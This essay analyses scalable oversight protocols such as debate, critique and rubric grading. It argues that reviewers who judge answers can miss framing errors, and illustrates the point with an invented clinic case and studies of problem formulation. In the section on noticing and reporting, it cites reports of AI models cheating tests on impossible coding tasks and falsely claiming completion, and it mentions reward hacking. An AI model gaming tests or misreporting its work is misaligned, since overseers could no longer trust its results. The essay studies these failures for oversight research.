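# Overseers who can judge answers but not question the framing

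## Scalable oversight and the framing of a task

Scalable oversight is a family of methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor could not reliably check unaided. The supervisor may be a person or a weaker AI model standing in for one. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite two slightly different definitions. One, from 2016, concerns how best to use limited human oversight during training. The other, from 2022, concerns systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". So people may need help because there is too much to check, or because they cannot tell whether an output is right.

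Human reviewers' attention is already scarce. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume to overwhelm human review long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

A shortage of competence is harder for the overseers themselves to notice. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which people make systematic errors of judgement. Deciding how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about its successor is one such task. Training can make the problem worse. Usually, people rate a model's answers, the ratings become a reward (a number that training pushes the model to increase),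 and the model learns to produce whatever earned high ratings. The mistakes that remain are then the ones raters tend to miss.

A scalable oversight protocol helps an overseer judge an answer before rating it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) defines such a protocol by what it produces, which is a training signal for a highly capable AI from a weaker judge. The same procedures can also run after training, to catch false or harmful outputs during use. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) lists both purposes.

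### Debate, critique and rubric grading

Three of the many protocols cover most of the ways a reviewer, meaning any person or model that evaluates an answer, can get help.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems answer the same question and then argue against each other before a judge, who names the winner. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version used for training at Google DeepMind. One system solves a mathematics problem and the other criticises the solution. A weaker model then votes eight times on whether the solver wins, and each side's reward is its share of the votes, apart from small penalties.

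In critique, a model reads a question and an answer and lists the faults it finds. A reviewer reads the list and rates the answer, and that rating can serve as the answerer's reward. The critic needs its own reward. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) had contractors rate critiques of computer code, trained a second model to predict the ratings, and used its predictions to reward the critic.

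*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes rubric grading, which involves no debate. A verifier, usually a model, marks each of a task's weighted criteria as met or not met, and the weighted total becomes a reward between 0 and 1. A model can also write the criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model wrote 7 to 20 of them for each prompt, working from a reference answer.

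These protocols overlap. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed the rebuttal rounds from their debates about code and logic puzzles and saw no measurable change in the judge's performance, so most of the benefit came from a single independent critique. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while weaker AI judges mostly gained little and sometimes got worse. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, so the rules are still fairly easy to change.

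### What a task takes as given

All of these results concern answers. Carro and colleagues wrote a true statement and a false one for each item and gave one to each debater. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues took existing question sets and cut each question down to two options, one of them correct. This design is sensible because it lets researchers count correct verdicts, but it also guarantees from the start that one of the debated answers is correct.

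The theory starts similarly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives the usual formal picture, in which our true preferences are a function *f* from a set of inputs *X* to a set of outputs *Y*, and *f* is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. Oversight means checking that the AI's output for an input *x* is *f*(*x*). In this picture, only the output can be wrong. The mathematics allows *Y* to include replies such as "nobody should be asking this", but it does not determine when such a reply is the correct value of *f*, so somebody has to decide that.

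The framing of a task is what the task takes as given: its presuppositions, the answers it allows, its measure of success and its scope. A framing error is a fault in the framing rather than in an answer. A framing challenge is a claim by an answerer, critic or reviewer that the task contains a framing error.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) uses "framing" in a different sense, to mean the way someone presents evidence, which can sway a judge even when every statement is true. This is separate from the problem of a badly framed question, because debaters can slant the evidence on a good question or argue honestly about a bad one.

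### Four kinds of framing error

Management researchers named this error long before there were AI systems to supervise. In *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, Mitroff and Featheringham (1974) defined the error of the third kind as the chance that someone has solved a problem other than the one that needed solving. For oversight, it helps to divide this error by which part of the framing is wrong.

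A presupposition is a statement that must be true for a question to have a true direct answer. Suppose a traveller asks which platform the night train leaves from, but the railway withdrew that train last year. The question falsely presupposes that the train still runs, so every platform number is a false answer.

An office worker asks the help desk for the quickest way to print a document and scan it back in, because a customer wants a PDF. The word processor can save a PDF directly, but the help desk could give an excellent answer about scanners without mentioning that option.

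**A wrong measure of success.** Tenants complain that the elevator is slow, and the landlord asks how to make it faster. In *To solve big issues like climate change, we need to reframe*, Wedell-Wedellsborg and Wichmann (2021) tell a version in which an experienced landlord puts up mirrors beside the elevator instead. The elevator is no faster, but the wait stops being annoying, which was the tenants' actual complaint.

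A question can have the wrong scope. For example, someone worried about the climate might ask which of their own habits to change. Wedell-Wedellsborg and Wichmann point out that most of a person's carbon footprint depends on socioeconomic status and on the shared emissions of the place where they live, which a list of habits won't address. They don't call the question worthless, but they say it can crowd out questions about companies and systems.

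A question with a false presupposition has no true direct answer, so a reviewer who checks each answer against the facts has some chance of noticing the problem. The other framing errors still allow true answers, so the same check can miss them. For example, there is a quickest way to print and scan a document, and a reviewer who confirms that the help desk found it is right about the answer.

This classification is a working tool, and others have divided the subject differently. *Smart Thinking for Crazy Times*, a later business book by Mitroff, lists five routes to solving the wrong problem. Two of them, too narrow a set of options and boundaries set too narrowly, match the missing option and the wrong scope. Ganzel, who reviewed the book for *Training* magazine, discussed a case that shows how hard it can be to tell whether a problem is the wrong one. The Make-a-Wish Foundation, which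 grants wishes to terminally ill children, had agreed to help a boy shoot a bear. Mitroff called this a textbook case of solving the wrong problem and suggested that the foundation could have taken "shooting" to mean photographing. Ganzel replied that the boy wanted to hunt, not to be a photographer.

The reply is fair. Mitroff had substituted a different wish more than he had found a fault in the problem. "Framing error" needs a standard if it is to mean more than a question the critic wishes had not been asked, and the least presumptuous standard is the asker's own purpose. The landlord wanted contented tenants and would be glad to hear about the mirrors.

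### The clinic's reminders

Patients at a hypothetical clinic miss 200 appointments a month. The manager asks an AI system which reminder text would reduce that number most, but most of the patients who miss appointments do so because no bus runs during clinic hours.

The system might propose a text that names the doctor, one that mentions the waiting list, or one that arrives the evening before instead of the same morning. A reviewer could compare these proposals carefully and pick the best one, but patients without a bus would still miss their appointments.

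The manager wants fewer missed appointments, and the question is badly put for that purpose because it allows only reminder texts as answers. It leaves out anything beyond the messages patients receive, such as opening hours and transport. One could call this a missing option or a wrong scope, but the two overlap and the label matters little. The manager's measure is sound. The question also presupposes that some text will work better than the rest, which is true at least if a few patients simply forget.

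In this case, a framing challenge would be a short remark such as "before choosing a text, check whether these patients can get here". It could come from the AI system, a second system criticising the first, or the person reviewing both. What would it take for one of them to make the remark, and for it to help?

### Noticing, reporting and being rewarded

To notice the error, someone needs information, such as the bus timetable or the reasons patients gave, and must pay enough attention to connect it with the question. Bodkin and colleagues list misspecified requirements among the flaws that get through when researchers do not read AI output carefully, so a hurried reviewer may miss the error.

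Whoever notices a problem with the framing must also be allowed to report it. If the answer form offers only texts A, B and C, a system that has worked out the bus problem cannot report it, and neither can a reviewer who can only choose which text wins.

A protocol can also reward reporting, meaning that a correct challenge to the framing scores higher than a compliant answer to the faulty task would have. For a system in training, reward probably matters most in the long run, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and challenges that are permitted but score badly will tend to disappear.

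There is some evidence that recognizing a flaw and naming it are separate abilities. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could write a critique naming the flaw. They found no clear trend of the second ability catching up with the first as models grew, which suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge they did not put into their critiques. The study looked at flaws in answers, so applying its result to flaws in questions is an inference, though a plausible one.

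Impossible coding tasks are a closer case, since they falsely presuppose that a correct solution exists. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from two developers' own reports in spring 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible tasks 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed the task in 29% of samples. These figures do not establish what either model had noticed. Still, the useful response was to say that the task could not be done, and in a large share of runs the models did something else.

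Human reviewers, too, are often allowed to object to a task but not rewarded for doing so. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues could decline tasks, and they declined 4%, typically because the task was not in English or was broken. Declining a task in effect reports a fault in it, but a declined task yields no rating, so no model learns from the refusal.

In the Google DeepMind experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge votes on whether the solver's final answer is correct. A critic who objected to the problem itself would be rewarded with votes only if the judge took the objection as a reason to mark the answer wrong. This hardly matters for mathematics problems with known answers, but it would matter a good deal for the clinic, because the reminder text may well be the right answer to the question the manager asked. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*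 (2026) uses a different rule, which includes a separate verdict for the claim that a question is ill-posed.

Little published work on oversight treats these abilities separately, so much of what follows comes from reading each protocol's rules with a case like the clinic in mind. Suppose one of the AI systems has seen the bus timetable. Under debate, critique and rubric grading, does anything help the others notice what it noticed, is there a place to say so, and is saying so rewarded?

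## How a wrong framing lets every answer pass

A reviewer can judge every answer to a question correctly without learning that the question was badly framed. Logicians who study questions have terms that explain part of this.

### Direct and corrective answers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Questions* (Cross and Roelofsen, revised May 2026) takes its basic terms from Belnap and Steel's 1976 book *The Logic of Questions and Answers*. In their words, a direct answer "completely, but just completely, answers the question", but it need not be true. A corrective answer denies one of the question's presuppositions, and most theorists do not count it as a direct answer.

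The question "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" has two direct answers, yes and no, and both assume that the meeting took place. "The meeting did not take place" is a corrective answer.

Another example in the encyclopedia is the question of whether Jones lives in Italy, Spain or Germany. On one reading, this question has exactly three direct answers and presupposes that one of them is true. If Jones lives in Portugal, a reviewer who can only choose among the three will choose a false one, however good the evidence is. So a fixed list of options adds the presupposition that the right answer is on the list.

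Wiśniewski (2015), in *Semantics of Questions*, reports that theorists disagree about the reply "nobody" to the question "Who likes Mary?" Some would treat it as an ordinary direct answer. Others hold that the question presupposes that somebody likes Mary, so the reply corrects that presupposition. In a review procedure, whoever writes the answer form settles this by including or omitting "none of these".

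Some formal theories of questions have trouble distinguishing corrections from ordinary answers. Suppose someone asks, "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?" and is told that Ann isn't coming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply dispels the issue without resolving it as intended. One standard theory treats a question as a division of all the possibilities into complete answers, and in its basic form it cannot capture this difference. The formal picture of oversight as checking an output against *f*(*x*) has a similar gap.

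Logicians call a question sound if at least one of its direct answers is true. "Which natural number is smaller than 0?" is unsound. The clinic manager's question about reminder texts is sound by this definition. A theory by Ginzburg, which Wiśniewski also describes, comes closer to explaining the manager's difficulty. In it, whether an answer resolves a question depends partly on the asker's purpose, so a true direct answer can still leave the asker's problem unresolved.

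### Correct answers that mislead

In the 1978 paper *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*, Kaplan imagines someone querying a university database about a course called CIS500. The user asks which students got an F in spring 1977, and the database returns nil. The user asks whether anyone failed, and the answer is no. The user could now reasonably believe that the course had gone very well. But when the user asks how many people passed, the answer is zero. The user learns that the university didn't offer the course that spring only after asking whether it did.

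Every one of these replies is true, so a reviewer who checked them against the records would pass them all.

Kaplan's explanation relies on the idea of a presumption, which is weaker than a presupposition. Every direct answer to a question entails the question's presuppositions, so if a presupposition is false, no direct answer is true. A presumption is a statement that all but one of the direct answers entail. If it is false, the remaining answer, typically "none", "no" or "zero", is true.

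People usually take a direct reply as a sign that their assumptions were fine. A cooperative respondent would therefore say that the university did not offer CIS500 that spring, rather than answer "none". The user loses nothing, because if the course was not offered, nobody got an F in it. But both replies are correct, so a reviewer who grades only for correctness has no reason to prefer the cooperative one.

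Kaplan built a pilot system, CO-OP, that gives such corrections. It treats "Which students got Fs in linguistics courses?" as a chain of four linked sets: students, Fs, courses and linguistics. If the search comes back empty, CO-OP searches for the nine shorter stretches of the chain and reports a smallest one that is also empty. It might reply that it knows of no linguistics courses. The system needs no special knowledge of universities, because it takes the assumptions from the wording of the question and checks them against the database.

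These checks run only after an empty result. In a sample session on a research centre's database, a user asks who the contact at NASA Headquarters is. Each project there has its own contact, and CO-OP prints the whole list without correcting the assumption that there is only one. This does little harm, because the user can see the mistake from the list. At the clinic, however, a search for the best reminder text returns a text, and nothing in that result would lead anyone to look up the buses.

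### Guarantees that depend on a promise

Computer scientists have a precise way to describe a procedure that works only under a stated condition. Even, Selman and Yacobi (1984), in *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography*, define a promise problem as a pair of conditions on an input *x*: a promise *Q*(*x*) and a property *R*(*x*). A program solves the problem if it meets this requirement:

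For every *x*, if *Q*(*x*) is true, the program halts and outputs "yes" exactly when *R*(*x*) is true.

The definition requires nothing when *Q*(*x*) is false. For example, you can look up a name in a printed phone book by opening it in the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the name, and repeating. The method is reliable on the promise that the names are in alphabetical order. On a shuffled book it still finishes quickly and gives an answer, but the answer may be wrong.

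Goldreich's *Three Relatively Advanced Topics* (2012) extends the idea to search problems, where the output is a solution instead of a yes or no. This format is closer to most of the work people give AI systems.

Two programs can solve the same promise problem and still disagree on every input outside the promise. Work by Even and colleagues shows that one valid solution outputs "no" on all such inputs and another outputs "yes". Testing a program only on inputs inside the promise does not reveal which behaviour it has.

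One of their examples resembles a debate. The input is a pair of logical formulas, with the promise that exactly one is satisfiable. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. The task is to decide whether the first formula is satisfiable. Under the promise, an assignment that satisfies the second formula proves that the first is unsatisfiable, but without the promise it proves nothing about the first.

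Judges in two-option debate experiments, such as those of Carro and colleagues, can reason in the same way. Exactly one answer is correct, so a convincing refutation of one is evidence for the other. If both answers are wrong, a judge who still reasons this way will take a valid refutation of one false answer as evidence for the other. This is an inference from the definition given by Even and colleagues, who were not writing about oversight.

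When a program can test the promise quickly, it can first reject any input that fails the test. Similarly, a traveller who assumes that a night train still runs can quickly check. But testing the promise can be harder than solving the problem that relies on it. Even and colleagues prove that checking whether exactly one of two formulas is satisfiable is at least as hard as checking whether a single formula is, and they expect it to be harder. Likewise, checking the assumption that one of two research plans is right could take longer than checking either plan.

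A question with a false presupposition resembles an input outside the promise of a promise problem, because the review still produces a winner but its guarantee no longer applies. The comparison is imperfect, since a promise problem states its promise, whereas people rarely list what their questions presuppose. Also, a program is allowed to output anything when the promise is broken, but the traveller still needs to get home and would benefit from an answer that corrects the mistake.

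The comparison also doesn't cover the clinic. The manager's question has a true answer, so it satisfies the promise a logician would attach to it. One could add a promise that the best text is about as good as anything else the clinic could do. But a task can break that promise slightly or badly, so describing the clinic's case takes a quantity instead of a yes or no.

### Framing loss and answer loss

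Suppose the clinic can afford one change this year. Moving its opening hours to fit the bus timetable would save 90 of the 200 appointments patients miss each month. The best possible reminder text would save 10, and the one the reviewer picks would save 4.

Framing loss is the value of the best available action minus the value of the best answer that the framing allows. Here it is 90 − 10 = 80 appointments. Answer loss is the value of the best answer that the framing allows minus the value of the answer chosen, which is 10 − 4 = 6. The two add up to the total loss because the value of the best text cancels out:

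(90 − 10) + (10 − 4) = 90 − 4 = 86

If debate, critique or rubric grading only compares texts, it can reduce only the 6, so even a flawless comparison would recover about 7% of the total loss. The reviewer would still get a perfect score when tested, because they picked the best text.

Every platform number is equally useless to the traveller who asks about the withdrawn night train. The reviewer could not have chosen a better one, so the answer loss is zero and the whole loss comes from the framing.

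This split is simple arithmetic. The closest published work seems to be by Mitroff and Featheringham, who studied how the value of a problem state changes as people conceptualize the problem differently. They defined their error as a probability. Framing loss is instead an amount, which is more useful here because a slightly wrong question may cause almost no loss.

A wrong measure of success complicates the split. Suppose the landlord with the slow elevator receives two bids, one for a faster motor and one for a slower motor with mirrored doors. A reviewer who judges by speed picks the faster motor, but the tenants would have been happier with the mirrors. By the definition this is answer loss, because the mirrored doors were among the permitted answers. Measuring speed more accurately cannot reduce this loss and may even make the wrong choice more certain. Perfect comparison removes the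 answer loss only when the reviewer's measure ranks the answers by how well they serve the asker's purpose.

### The error of the third kind

The term "error of the third kind" comes from statistics. In the standard theory of statistical testing, the two kinds of error are finding an effect that isn't there and missing one that is. Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, added a third, "giving the right answer to the wrong problem".

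In one of the paper's cases, a geneticist wanted to compare how quickly mutations increase with the dose of gamma rays and with the dose of neutrons. About 7% of the neutron dose came from gamma rays, so the geneticist reduced the neutron doses by 7% before handing over the data. But the mutation counts still included those caused by the gamma rays. The statistician fitted the two slopes, ran the test the geneticist had asked for and considered the job finished. Asking how the doses had been corrected would have uncovered the problem. Kimball blames most such errors on poor communication, with researchers leaving out context to save time and consultants not asking for it.

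Other statisticians have used the name differently. Mosteller (1948), in *A k-Sample Slippage Test for an Extreme Population*, had already applied it to correctly rejecting a null hypothesis of no difference for the wrong reason. A researcher comparing several populations might be right that one of them differs but pick the wrong one. Wuensch (2005), in *Controlling Type III Errors*, discusses Kaiser's 1960 definition, which is detecting a real effect but getting its direction backwards. Both are wrong conclusions about a good question, so they belong with answer loss. Wuensch also cites Raiffa's 1968 version, solving the wrong problem precisely, which is much closer to Kimball's.

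The statistician can also introduce the error. *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* argues that many statisticians replace the question a researcher needs to ask with one that is easier to handle mathematically. Some of these substitutions are unnecessary, because standard methods could have answered the original questions.

As a remedy, the *Management Science* paper *Dialectical Decision Theory* proposed a dialectical method, which sets opposing views of a problem against each other. This gives some reason to hope that AI debate could also help with framing, provided the debaters are allowed to argue about the problem as well as the answers.

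### Small framing losses and revealing failures

This doesn't mean that framing losses are usually large. If most of the clinic's patients forgot their appointments, moving the hours might save 12 while the best text still saved 10. The framing loss would be 2 and the answer loss 6, so comparing texts carefully could recover three quarters of the total loss. The framing loss is zero for a well-posed mathematics problem whose only purpose is to get the answer.

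The right framing also depends on which actions are available. If a regional authority sets the clinic's hours and refuses to change them, the manager's narrow question may be the right one. An AI system that sees only the question may be unable to tell whether the hours can be changed.

Published cases cannot show how common large losses from wrong framing are. Kimball points out that errors of the third kind become known only when somebody corrects them, and supposes that many stay hidden for each one that is known.

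Sometimes a bad result exposes a wrong framing. Kimball tells of an engineer who had a list of 19 particle sizes and wanted the mean and variance of the distribution they came from. The engineer's method could not detect particles below a certain size, so a busy statistician handed over a paper on samples with a missing tail. The engineer then calculated a statistic that fell far outside the range of the paper's key table. The arithmetic was right, so the engineer went back to the statistician, and this time they talked about how the engineer had made the measurements. The 19 sizes were cut-off points fixed by the timing of the experiment, not a sample. The quantities that varied by chance were the percentages of particles above each cut-off, so the problem called for a different method.

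Something similar could happen at the clinic. If even the best text saves only 10 appointments out of 200, the manager may start to wonder about the other 190, but only if somebody sees that number. A judge who reports only which of two texts is better gives the same verdict whether they save 4 and 10 appointments or 104 and 110. A fairly good answer can also hide the problem. If the best text had saved 60 appointments, the manager would probably have been pleased and stopped there, even though the clinic would still have done better to move its hours.

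## What research on problem formulation has found

The clinic example is invented, but researchers have watched real organizations turn a broad goal into a specific task, a process they call problem formulation. Most of this research is about prediction software or management teams, so applying it to debate, critique and rubric grading requires some inference.

### How a good lead became a credit score

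Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe a project at a large American e-commerce and media company, where one of them worked as a data scientist for six months. The study draws on more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes, and it uses pseudonyms.

A subsidiary, CarCorp, collects the details of people with poor credit who want a car loan and sells these "leads" to car dealers. Its project manager wanted better leads, so that dealers would keep buying them. When defining a good lead, some colleagues pointed to the person's salary, and others to whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They all agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, which came to mean that the dealer could get the person a loan. Dealers have different approval rules, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve them.

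The data scientists then found that few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, which left too little data for matching. The analysts turned to credit scores, which weigh heavily in approvals. CarCorp had scores for only about 10% of its leads, and only as ranges, which varied by supplier. Market analysis and some word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval. So the team simplified the task again, to predicting whether someone's score was above 500.

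Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies, meaning measurable stand-ins for something harder to measure. Each proxy was chosen for a practical reason, such as missing data or ranges that did not line up. Business analysts, data scientists and managers all contributed, and nobody set out to change the goal. Yet the final task could treat people quite differently from the earlier one. Under matching, someone with a score of 480 might still reach a dealer who had approved similar people before, whereas with a cut-off at 500, perhaps no dealer would hear of them. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that matching was fairer, because it would also have copied any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. The team did not explicitly debate either effect.

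No later review corrected the choice, because the team never finished a model. The predictions were at best slightly better than a coin flip, partly because many people had scores between 476 and 525, a range that straddles the cut-off. The team tried free tax data, considered buying credit data, and gave up about two months later. Afterwards, a business analyst explained that people have thousands of different reasons for bad credit, so low scores are hard to tell apart. This explains why the last version of the task was hard, but doesn't show whether that version was a good way to find better leads.

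An accurate model would probably not have led anyone to reopen the question either. Developers usually test a model on examples labelled the same way as its training examples. Passi and Barocas give the example of police forces that use arrests as a stand-in for crime. If developers train a model on arrest records and test it on more arrest records, a high score shows that it predicts arrests. The test cannot reveal crimes that led to no arrest, or neighbourhoods where the police arrest more people for the same behaviour.

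Even a review with legal weight can leave a model's prediction target unquestioned. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) discusses an investigation of the American lender Upstart, which began with a 2020 agreement between the company, a civil rights organization and a law firm. To find a lending model that would disadvantage Black applicants less, the investigators tried many combinations of input variables, though the choice of inputs is only one of the choices that go into building a model. They found a less discriminatory version that was somewhat less accurate, but Upstart had updated its model before they finished.

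Black and colleagues also surveyed about 1,000 papers on fairness in machine learning and found that few dealt with problem formulation. In a class exercise, they asked 37 graduate students, all of whom had taken a machine learning course, to describe a prediction task in an area such as finance or medicine. Some members of the organ transplant team described the task as deciding who should receive an organ, and others as predicting who would. A model that perfectly predicted who would receive an organ would repeat whatever mistakes hospitals make now. The exercise was short and had no comparison group, but it suggests that technical training alone doesn't teach people to notice the difference.

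### A health algorithm that predicted cost

CarCorp's project failed too early to show the effects of using a wrong target. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined an algorithm already in use across the United States. Health systems used it to choose patients for programs that give people with complex health needs extra help, such as attention from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, algorithms of this kind are applied to about 200 million Americans a year.

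The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to give each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically put forward the top 3% for the program and asked doctors to consider anyone else above the 55th percentile.

The algorithm was meant to find patients with great health needs, but the developer had trained it to predict their medical costs in the following year. This was a reasonable choice because sicker people usually cost more, insurers record costs carefully, and the program was partly intended to save money. It was also normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

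By that measure the algorithm treated the two groups almost equally. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were much sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Their blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia were also worse.

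The gap arose because the health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, the demands of jobs and child care, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated Black patients' needs.

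Ordinary fairness checks would have missed this problem. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, describe several common ones. One is to remove sensitive information, but the algorithm already left out race. Another is to compare how often each group is selected. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, so this check would have shown them doing well. American employment regulators use a rule of thumb that no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. Here, the selection rate for White patients works out at about 63% of the rate for Black patients, so the rule would have flagged the wrong group. Comparing predicted with actual costs for each race would also have found little wrong, because the problem was visible only when comparing the patients' health.

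Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
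| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients also accounted for less of the total spending, so anyone who judged the models by cost would have preferred the one that predicted cost. A more famous figure from the study, a rise in the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally healthy.

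Doctors had a chance to correct the ranking, since they saw details from patients' records and could recommend people for the program. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues credit the doctors with correcting a small part of the bias, although the difference from random choice was not statistically significant. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so these figures don't measure the doctors' judgement alone. The doctors were in a similar position to many human reviewers of AI work, because they had relevant knowledge and permission to use it but started from somebody else's ranking.

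The error was fairly easy to reduce. The manufacturer confirmed the gap on its own data from almost 3.7 million patients, in which Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined health with cost, keeping the rest of the method. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Noticing the error was harder because it required medical records that the cost predictions did not depend on, and outside researchers rarely see such records alongside a commercial algorithm's scores.

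Health was clearly a better target than cost in the hospital case, but the choice of target can also matter when several are reasonable. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) studied such situations in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*. Using a dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, they counted how many patients would move into or out of the selected group under different choices. Switching between targets, or combining them with different weights, could change the selection considerably more than switching between nearly equally accurate models for one target. So a reviewer who compares only models for a given target may be settling the less important choice.

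Looking at the wider situation can leave the target unchanged. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes the "framing trap", which is the failure to model the whole system in which a goal such as fairness has to hold. For example, a court might have a tool that accurately predicts which defendants will reoffend, but someone who examines only the tool will miss how judges' responses to its scores affect the outcome.

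The management theorist Chris Argyris had made a related distinction in the 1970s. In single-loop learning, an organization corrects its mistakes but keeps its goals and assumptions. In double-loop learning, it questions those as well. A thermostat set to 68 degrees corrects the temperature of a room but cannot evaluate whether 68 is the right setting. A hospital that kept improving its cost predictions would be doing single-loop learning, and it would need double-loop learning to question whether it should predict cost at all.

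### Why teams of specialists frame problems narrowly

One remedy is to involve more kinds of people. At the clinic, a receptionist or a driver might have mentioned the buses. In *A Theory of Strategic Problem Formulation*, Baer, Dirks and Nickerson (2008) argue that hard problems need a mixed team, because no individual knows enough, but that the differences between the members also make it harder for them to formulate the problem well.

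Their theory starts from symptoms, such as the 200 missed appointments. A team does well if it finds many alternative explanations that each identify a cause of at least one symptom. Baer and colleagues call this comprehensiveness. They don't ask for a complete list, because nobody knows how many explanations a complicated problem has.

Members of a mixed team know different things, but they tend to discuss what they all already know. Unfamiliar information takes longer to explain, and nobody can be sure in advance that it matters. In one experiment that Baer and colleagues cite, groups discussed 46% of the facts every member had read, but only 18% of those that only one member had read. The receptionist's knowledge of the buses could go unmentioned in the same way.

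Specialists also understand the same problem in different ways. At a hospital system that wanted to provide "high-quality care", doctors took the phrase to mean good medical procedures, while a chaplain thought of reverence and quality of life. At a consumer products company, marketing staff assumed that new products would help revenue and the brand, but production staff expected them to disrupt manufacturing and raise costs. People often leave such assumptions unspoken, so they can argue for a long time without finding the source of their disagreement. The conflict uses up attention and trust they need to understand the problem.

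Finally, team members want different things. Those with the most at stake may dominate the discussion or hold back information that would hurt their case. They may also define the problem by proposing a solution early. When a business school heard complaints about its graduates' analytic skills, committee members from accounting and finance quickly suggested more courses in accounting and finance. The clinic manager may have had no selfish motive, but asking for a better reminder text had much the same effect.

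Baer and colleagues propose a process with two phases before anyone may discuss solutions. In the first, the team lists symptoms, and in the second it lists possible causes. Both phases follow the same steps:

1. A facilitator sets the rules and stops people from jumping ahead.
2. Everyone writes down ideas in silence. They then take turns reading them out, and the group discusses each one.
3. The group writes a document that every member must accept.
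4. People outside the group read the document and add what is missing.

Writing in silence gets each person's knowledge onto paper before the most forceful speaker can steer the discussion. Requiring unanimous agreement gives everyone a veto and a reason to explain what they mean. Outside readers can supply facts that the whole team lacks, and team members may behave better when their reputation is at stake. *Microfoundations of strategic problem formulation* (Baer, Dirks and Nickerson, 2013), the published version of the theory, calls the process collaborative structured inquiry.

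The evidence for the process as a whole is thin. Baer and colleagues describe its use at the consumer products company, the business school and the hospital system, where managers and participants were pleased with the results. The business school's faculty unanimously backed a new program after earlier attempts had ended in acrimony. But the cases had no comparison groups, and a team can be unanimous about the wrong problem. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that these cases are not an empirical test.

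There is better evidence that organizations often formulate problems badly at first. In 1981, Lyles studied 33 cases from large American companies and found that managers had to reformulate the problem in 75% of them. Baer and colleagues cite research in which organizations avoided formulations that reflected badly on past decisions, and senior managers sometimes denied that a problem existed by disputing its symptoms.

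The theory also gives a reason for caution about the dialectical method. Baer and colleagues point out that such methods generally start from proposed solutions and work back to the assumptions behind them. If the proposals miss part of the problem, examining their assumptions may miss it too, and the same caution applies to AI debate. Advocates of two reminder texts could question each other about tone and timing without mentioning the buses, since both want to send a message.

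### When the evidence shares an assumption

Members of a mixed team at least bring different knowledge, whereas copies of one AI model have the same training and may well share the same blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues raise this worry, among others, in their paper on a plan to have AI agents do much of the research into whether the next generation of AI is safe.

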